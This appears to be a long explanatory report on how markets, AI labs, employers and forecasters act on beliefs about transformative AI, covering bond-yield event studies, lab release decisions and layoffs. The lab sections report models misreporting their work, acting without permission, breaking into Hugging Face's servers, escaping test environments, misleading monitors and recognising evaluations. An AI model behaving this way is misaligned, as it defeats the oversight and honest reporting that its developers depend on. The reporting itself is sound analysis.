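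But revenue growth doesn't settle whether the prices are reasonable. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and expects growth to pick up again. If competition is the reason, it could also force down the prices AI companies charge, which would make AI a disappointing investment despite its huge success for users. Slower growth would also make it harder for Anthropic to pay for its computing contracts, 70% of which it cannot cancel, by Tully's count.

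If prices collapsed, the damage would depend on who had supplied the money. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in October 2025 that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis because companies weren't paying for the boom with debt. But companies were already borrowing more. In December the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the big technology companies, mostly as loans.

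## What do market prices reveal about investors' beliefs?

Companies may spend on AI mainly because their rivals do, so their budgets are a poor guide to what they expect from it. Government bond prices may be a better guide, because most buyers have no AI product to sell. Anyone who thinks AI will transform the economy within 30 years should also factor that into the price of a 30-year bond.

A bond's *yield* is the yearly return that a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. The payments are fixed, so a higher price means a lower yield. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $82.03 if it yields 2%, and $82.84 if it yields 1.9%. The two yields differ by ten *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point). The *real* interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Investors can observe it fairly directly from the yields on TIPS, which are US Treasury bonds whose payments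 rise with inflation.

### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has less reason to save. People who expect AI to make them rich will want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect it to kill everyone will see no point in saving. Both groups lend less and borrow more, so real interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend.

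The standard formula is:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. Impatience, *ρ*, is the return people demand just for waiting, and *γ* measures how much they dislike consuming more in some years than in others.

The example of someone lending a dollar for a year shows where the formula comes from. A dollar next year is worth less to the lender than a dollar today for two reasons. The lender is impatient, which lowers the dollar's value by about *ρ*. The lender will also be richer by *g*, and an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. If *γ* is 1, being 1% richer makes the extra dollar worth about 1% less, and if *γ* is 2, about 2% less. Together, the two effects lower the dollar's value by roughly *ρ* + *γg*, so the lender needs at least that much interest.

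Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. With growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone comes to expect growth of 10%, the rate rises to 11%.

Now add a yearly chance of extinction, *δ*. The lender gets no benefit from the loan if everyone dies, and needs extra interest to make up for that risk:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to a risk of about 7% a year, since a 93% chance of surviving each year compounds to roughly 50% over ten years. With ordinary growth of 2%, this risk would raise the real interest rate from 3% to about 10%. The rate in the boom example is so similar that nobody could tell from yields alone whether investors expected a boom or extinction.

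Both examples assume that investors agree and are sure of the odds. When fast growth is only a possibility, it raises interest rates by less than the average growth forecast suggests. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of 10% growth for the next ten years, and an 80% chance of 2%. Average growth is 3.6%, which would give a rate of 4.6%. But the ten-year rate would be only about 4.2%, because savings are most useful if growth is slow and people stay relatively poor, so savers give that outcome more weight.

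### What low rates seemed to show in 2023

Chow and colleagues put several AI timelines into a fuller version of this model. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing human extinction and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
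| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never gone above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used. They concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, believers in short timelines could profit by betting that rates would rise. They noted that Paul Christiano had written publicly about making such a bet.

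The argument depends on real interest rates following growth expectations in practice as well as in theory. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the essay, found that higher real rates in four rich countries tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Real rates showed a similar relationship with forecasters' growth expectations for 89 countries. But the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. The data also include no growth rates close to 30%.

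There is almost no direct evidence on how the prospect of extinction affects saving and investment, so Chow and colleagues drew on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But they are only weak evidence about how fear of extinction would affect Treasury bond prices, since many people who fear AI presumably still pay into a pension.

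The 2023 paper sets out exceptions to the growth half of the argument as well. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. AI might also invent goods so desirable that extra money stays valuable no matter how rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

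### Yields fell when new models came out

Interest rates are a crude measure of beliefs about AI because wars, budgets and central banks also affect them. An event study partly avoids this problem by measuring how prices move around dated news. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) averages the movement of US yields around 15 dates of major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a new model makes investors expect transformative AI sooner, the formula implies that yields should rise. Instead, long-term yields fell by more than 12 basis points between three weeks before and three weeks after a release.

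MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, mistakenly says that bond prices fell. Yields fell, which means that prices rose. The summary also quotes Isaiah Andrews, who had thought that any effect would probably be a rise in growth expectations and found the decline "very, very surprising".

In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi published a much-revised version, now called *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* It covers 30 model release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the drop.

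The new version also separates good news about AI progress from bad. Andrews and Farboodi grouped releases by how the median forecast date for general AI moved on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13, and yields fell significantly only around the 17. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise around those 17, because faster progress should mean more growth or more danger, and both should raise rates.

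To see whether chance could explain this, they drew thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, these sets produced a movement as large as the one around the 17 "faster" releases less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side, and 4% in a window of 30. A second test, which shifts the yields in time relative to the release dates, gave 3% and 12% for the same two windows.

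Andrews and Farboodi changed their interpretation more than their main result between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their paper. In 2025 they used their formula in reverse to infer investors' beliefs from yields. They took lower yields to mean that investors expected less growth, or thought an extreme future (extinction or limitless abundance) less likely, and suggested that new models may have "fueled pessimism". The 2026 version still includes the calculation. If *γ* is 2, the average model release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance investors assigned to an extreme future by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases the first figure adds up to about 1.5 points, more than half of the 2.5% growth expected by the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed. Andrews and Farboodi now call such numbers surprisingly large and give much more attention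 to other explanations. They conclude only that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, and leave open whether investors expect it to make people richer or poorer.

Extinction would make ordinary bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move the prices of both in the same proportion. But the paper found that ordinary bonds rose more than TIPS at longer maturities. Less fear of extinction, or less hope of limitless abundance, therefore can't fully explain the price changes around the releases.

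Yields did not rise around the 13 "slower" releases, which is also odd. Andrews and Farboodi suspect these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones.

### Open-weight models and the problem of small samples

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds many open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the releases of the 24 closed models and rose by about ten around those of the 23 open ones. Across all 47, the change was close to zero.

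This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which investors react to AI progress itself, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around releases of both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later, the distinction that matters most in the new version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. The two studies cover different models and periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, but Björkegren's sample also includes Alibaba, Mistral, and open models from Google and OpenAI.

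Investors may think that open models will spread the gains more widely or lead more firms to borrow money for their own computers. The difference could also be due to chance, because the sample is small.

Ten basis points is a small move for a long-term bond yield. The ten-year real yield rose by 29 basis points between 6 and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If yields typically drift by 30 basis points around a release for reasons unrelated to AI, the average over 30 separate periods would still typically drift by 30/√30, or about 5.5 basis points. An average fall of ten basis points would be less than twice that.

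The windows also overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and each of the longer windows covers 61 trading days, so an average trading day belongs to more than two windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate them, but this works fully only if every release has the same effect.

Other news may also have coincided with the releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank sent investors rushing into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the faster releases, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. In a separate test, yields fell more when the Metaculus forecast shifted more in the shorter window, but not reliably in the longer one.

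The investment firm PIMCO instead looked only at the release days themselves. In its *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, the real rate that investors expected for the five years starting five years ahead fell by about one percentage point in total on 43 release days. It still rose by about one point overall from January 2023, so it must have risen by about two points on all the other days. This result makes it less likely that the long windows created the pattern, but many of the releases are the same, so it is hardly an independent sample.

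### Why might good news about AI lower yields?

If the pattern is real, investors could be pessimistic about growth, as the 2025 version suggested, or they could be optimistic and still want to own more bonds.

Investors may expect the gains from AI to go to few people. The abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The simple formula would put that rate at 12%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, so they want to save more.

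The economist Ricardo Caballero has a more optimistic explanation for lower yields, which Andrews and Farboodi also discuss. AI makes shareholders richer, and rich people save a larger share of their wealth. Some of those savings go into safe assets, which lowers their yields even if nearly everyone ends up better off.

PIMCO emphasises fear of losing work. People who think AI may take their job save more as a precaution and prefer safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty was behind the fall in yields, but their calculation concerns national consumption. It may not capture the fears of, for example, a paralegal who is confident about national growth but worried about next year's salary.

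There is also a fiscal explanation, which Kung and Paron give with Hanno Lustig in an April 2026 article, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Taxes pay for government debt. When the economy grows faster, the American government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its bonds should become more valuable. The three estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and lower ordinary yields by about 70 basis points. At that rate, the nine-basis-point fall they measured around 17 releases would need only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth.

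Such a small change in beliefs is much easier to accept than a loss of 1.5 points of growth. But the estimate depends on Congress not giving away the extra revenue in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s. Kung and Paron also project that budget balances over the next 30 years will have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, so all of the debt's present value has to come from budget balances after 2055. And if investors had come to see the government as a safer borrower, the cost of insuring against its default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

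Björkegren's result is a further problem for the fiscal explanation, because an open model that raises productivity should also increase tax revenue. The result fits better with explanations about who gets the gains, since open models may spread profits that closed models would concentrate in a few companies. This is a reason to examine those explanations further, but not a strong one, because the difference between open and closed models is still so uncertain.

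### Real rates at the end of 2026

The US ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported in August that real rates across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the increase in ten-year American yields since February was in the real component rather than inflation.

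The direction of the rise in real rates fits Chow and colleagues' argument, but its size is modest. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, a real rate of 2.91% corresponds to growth of 1.9% a year, which is ordinary. If instead AI explains the entire rise since 2022, and investors in 2022 saw no chance of a decade of 10% growth, they would now have to put that chance at about 23%.

AI can also raise interest rates without changing anyone's expectations of growth, because the companies building data centres borrow so much. *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a study by AMRO, a body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. According to the study, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first nine months of 2026, a fifth of what the US Treasury raised in bonds of ten years or longer.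 On days when these companies announced new bonds, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more than on other days, and the real yield by 3.1. If none of the increases had reversed, the 14 announcements in the study would have added about half a percentage point to the ten-year yield.

AMRO's economists think investors wanted a higher return for buying so much long-term debt, and may also have been revising their estimates of how much investment the AI boom needs. In either case, the borrowers took on the debt because they believed in AI. Even a bond buyer who thinks AI is worthless would ask for more interest when many new bonds are for sale.

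The economist Robin Brooks attributes the rise in yields mostly to government borrowing. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks 2026) compared saving and investment across the US economy and found that the budget deficit mattered far more than AI. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks 2026) looked at early November, when AI shares fell as investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centres. If AI were keeping yields high, they should have dropped too, but they barely moved. One week is weak evidence, and yields might have stayed high because the companies still had to pay for their data centres. But deficits are a large and well-documented cause of higher rates, so most of the rise is probably weak evidence about AI timelines. Anyone who followed the 2023 advice to bet on higher rates has been right about the direction, but perhaps wrong about the cause.

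Even a perfect measure of growth expectations would not show when investors expect AGI. An investor could be certain that AGI will arrive in 2027 and still agree with Karger and colleagues' economists that even rapid AI progress would raise growth to only 3.5%. Under the formula, that investor's required real rate would rise by just one percentage point. Today's yields are therefore easy to reconcile with a belief in very capable AI that spreads slowly, but hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in explosive growth or extinction within ten years, unless one of the exceptions to the formula applies.

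Corporate investment can suggest a different answer. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the spending of the five largest American technology companies, which risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow enough to cover it. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the paper infers high expected growth for the whole economy, with great uncertainty. Technology executives may expect more from AI than bond investors do. But rivalry also drives the executives' spending, and a pension fund or central bank may buy Treasury bonds because its rules require safe assets, whatever its managers think about AI.

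## How do beliefs shape the release and adoption of AI systems?

An AI company that holds back a model usually explains why, whereas bond investors seldom explain their trades. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company had measured with what it only expected. Employers also act on expectations when they buy AI tools or stop hiring, but their motives are harder to establish because they have many other reasons to cut costs.

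### GPT-2 and a harm nobody had seen

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. This was a change for OpenAI, which had promised openness at its founding in 2015 and had released GPT-1 freely, as Björkegren recounts. It then published larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

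OpenAI had measured how well GPT-2 wrote, but it had only forecast the harm the model might do. When it released the full model, it cited a Cornell University survey in which people gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, writes that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but that the concern was "highly reasonable" at the time. That seems fair. Delaying a model with few commercial uses by nine months had little downside, so even a small chance of serious harm could have justified it. But OpenAI never put a number on that chance, so nobody can say how wrong the forecast was.

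OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and its main successors closed. Björkegren mentions that the reason may have been commercial, because models had become economically useful and secrecy let their makers keep more of the value. OpenAI had no language model to sell in 2019, so the delayed release of GPT-2 is better evidence of sincere worry than the later secrecy is.

### How a written framework turns a forecast into a rule

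Starting in 2023, AI labs wrote down which capabilities would require which precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these documents share, including commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the company can protect against it. The company forecasts in advance that if a model can do X, someone could use it to cause harm Y unless safeguard Z is in place. Staff then only have to find out whether a new model can do X.

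OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, has two main thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

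The rule still leaves a lot to judgement. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework. According to Fortune (2025), a clause added in April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. How strictly OpenAI applies the framework may therefore depend on what it believes about its rivals.

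OpenAI has also used forecasts to decide when to prepare. Its models' score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. Two months later it deployed the first model it treated as High.

### Mythos Preview, a decision outside the rules

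On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, to find and fix security flaws. The main reason was that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected attackers to exploit such flaws if it sold the model to everyone. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) explains the restriction as a way to give the software industry time before other models catch up.

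The fear was far more specific than the one about GPT-2, but Anthropic's written framework did not produce the decision to hold the model back. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (a published safety assessment) that it made the decision because of the large increase in capabilities, and not because of the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* suggests two readings of this statement: either the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, or the model posed specific dangers, different from those of a general intelligence that had grown too powerful. A framework can cover only the dangers that people foresaw and wrote into it, and on both readings Anthropic's managers held the model back by their own judgement.

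Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic still thought the underlying abilities dangerous, so it had evidently changed its mind about how well safeguards could work. It also limited Mythos 5 and 5.1 to small groups of vetted organisations, according to the list of earlier releases on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, which makes it less likely that it restricted access mainly for publicity.

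### Astra: acting before the tests were finished

OpenAI's framework had a more direct effect that summer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the framework's Critical level. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

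The words "cannot rule out" make the rule apply at a much lower probability. If staff think there is a 10% chance that a model is Critical, OpenAI's rule requires the full precautions, while a rule that required proof would not require any. By the earlier formula, the precautions are worthwhile if they cost less than a tenth of the harm they would prevent.

The precaution turned out to be justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. Experts also saw it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

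But the framework was not the main reason OpenAI slowed its training. The company had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the Astra evidence as reasons for slowing down. It also estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. An actual accident thus seems to have led OpenAI to accept delays and extra computing when a written forecast alone had not.

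On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company released it despite its Critical rating because it judged its safeguards sufficient. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did.

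These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, told OpenAI that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way because the model so often recognised tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and it takes a test that a safe model always passes and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 7%. If a misaligned model would instead pass 95% of the time because it usually recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance only to 19%.

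### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the model completed difficult tasks better than earlier models. However, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often continued without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

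OpenAI measured this behaviour in its own tests. It could only forecast how much damage the model would do among real users, but the forecast was modest, since a model that misreports its work in tests will probably misreport it to customers. OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready, which suggests it meant what it said, but the sacrifice was limited because the company expected its next models to be even more capable.

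The shelving also exposed a gap in the framework, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed over how it tended to behave, while the framework's thresholds concern what a model is able to do. On the day of the confirmation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The decision would then come much earlier, when there is less to measure and the company has to rely more on forecasts.

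### Should the strongest models stay inside the labs?

By November the doubts had spread to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these people think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

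The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Mills's article gives no rates or test conditions that would let outsiders judge these observations. The greater fear is a forecast by one researcher, who expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, which would make many present safety methods useless. Two dozen sources also can't show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees.

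One proposal is for AI companies to use their strongest models only internally. Criminals could not then rent the models, and the companies would have fewer uses to monitor. The public could still benefit from the results, such as new mathematical proofs. The companies could also offer narrower products for business or science.

Anthropic replied to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model working inside a lab may have access to the code and systems the lab uses to build its next models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, and in its risk report on the model, the company considers whether such a model could tamper with its systems or alter the results of safety research. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after a series of incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards.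 According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping from closed test environments.

Keeping models internal therefore works well against misuse by outsiders but poorly against models that act against their developers' wishes. It might even increase the second risk, because a lab could still use its best model to develop a more powerful successor, and outsiders would have fewer chances to notice problems. People who mainly fear hackers should like the proposal, while those who mainly fear loss of control should prefer stricter limits on training, as Amodei did when he called in September for a slower pace.

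### Adopting AI before the benefits are clear

Most organisations have no say in which AI models exist, but they have to decide how much to rely on them. The British government, which hoped AI would make the state more productive, ran trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024. About 20,000 civil servants took part in the largest trial, and they estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Studies of software developers have found that people's own estimates of time saved can be badly wrong.

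Buying the licences could still make sense. If an hour of a civil servant's time costs £30, the claimed saving of 26 minutes a day is worth about £2,900 over a working year, while a licence costs roughly £300. The licence pays for itself if just over a tenth of that saving is real, and the department can cancel it if the saving never appears. Dismissing staff based on the same estimate would be much riskier, because experienced people are hard to replace.

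### Cutting jobs in anticipation

Some employers have cut jobs because of what they expect from AI. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world for the *Harvard Business Review*. Of these, 39% reported low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% reported large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people than normal for the same reason. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI that was already in use.

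In February 2026, however, economists including Nicholas Bloom published a much bigger survey, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

The wording may explain some of this gap, since an executive who laid people off in anticipation of AI's effects could truthfully answer that AI itself had changed nothing, but the samples probably explain more. Bloom's group used established panels chosen to represent many kinds of firms, so their survey is better for estimating how common AI-related cuts are. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is more useful for comparing motives among the firms that made cuts.

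In both surveys, the expected effects were larger than those already felt. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same among businesses in its region in August 2025. 1% of service firms had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, but 13% expected to in the next six.

Studies of employment do not settle whether such expectations are right. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in AI-exposed occupations to official records. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and they ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. But the surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work by themselves. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less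 exposed ones since late 2022.

The American result could mean that AI is replacing junior staff, as is usually assumed, or that employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them. Payroll records would look the same in either case. In April 2025, for example, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people. At the 15 largest technology companies, the share of new hires with up to a year's experience fell from 15% in both 2019 and 2023 to about 7% by late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects little recovery, with median forecasts for 2040 of 7.8% among experts and 10% among superforecasters. Some panelists blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy.

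### Is AI just an excuse?

Many economists suspect that firms cite AI to make ordinary layoffs look better. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, argued in January 2026 that some firms were presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was a problem such as earlier overhiring. Investors can reward the AI explanation. In February 2026 the payments company Block said it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to under 6,000, and its head, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. The shares rose by more than a fifth in after-hours trading. Block had more than doubled its workforce since 2019, so it may have been overstaffed regardless of AI.

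Most firms don't use AI as an excuse for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts in the United States, counted about 1.2 million in 2025, and employers attributed only some 55,000 of them to AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office workforce, but after Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October he said the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least".

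A firm's later behaviour should help show whether it sincerely expected AI to replace workers or used that forecast as an excuse to shrink its payroll. A firm that only wanted a smaller payroll has no reason to rehire when AI disappoints. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, probably believed its own forecast. It stopped hiring and announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the pursuit of lower costs had reduced quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

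## How accurate have experts and forecasters been about AI progress?

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. When predicting its effects, they greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, but overestimated how much time it would save experienced programmers and how much it would worry the public.

### Four surprises from 2022

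The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its superforecasters and specialists still disagreed about AI after months of debate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

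Four of those answers showed how far AI had come. Three were scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), and the fourth was that AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these outcomes.

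| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, both groups did much worse than that. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835.

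Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sometimes scores that badly. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 2.3% chance and 2.3% of them happen, their average score is an excellent 0.022, but their score on about one event in 43 is still a very poor 0.955.

The squared error also understates the difference between the two groups, since the experts had considered olympiad gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If a precaution were worth taking only above a 5% probability, an official would have taken it based on the experts' forecast but not the superforecasters'.

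Scores also depend on the questions. Metaculus once defended a score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no AI questions against critics who called it close to chance. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But if 29% of a set of questions turn out "yes", someone who knows nothing about AI can score about 0.206 by answering 29% every time. Metaculus found that its forecasts beat simple baselines like this one, which is better evidence of skill than the score alone.

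### One large surprise or four?

All four AI results depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone surprised by one was likely to be surprised by the rest. Multiplying the probabilities given to each result yields about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but this treats the results as independent and so overstates how poorly both groups did.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw a 10% chance of a burst of progress in language models. If the burst came, each of the four results would have an independent 90% chance of happening, and without it none would happen. The forecaster should then give each result a 9% chance, close to the superforecasters' average. All four together would get 6.6%, or about 1 in 15, so the forecast would be unlucky but hardly absurd.

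Earlier contests make bad luck a less convincing explanation for the tournament forecasters' errors. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. In the second year the machine learning researchers improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt's contests and the tournament both included the MATH benchmark, so they are not entirely independent evidence.

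The superforecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, which suggests that they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

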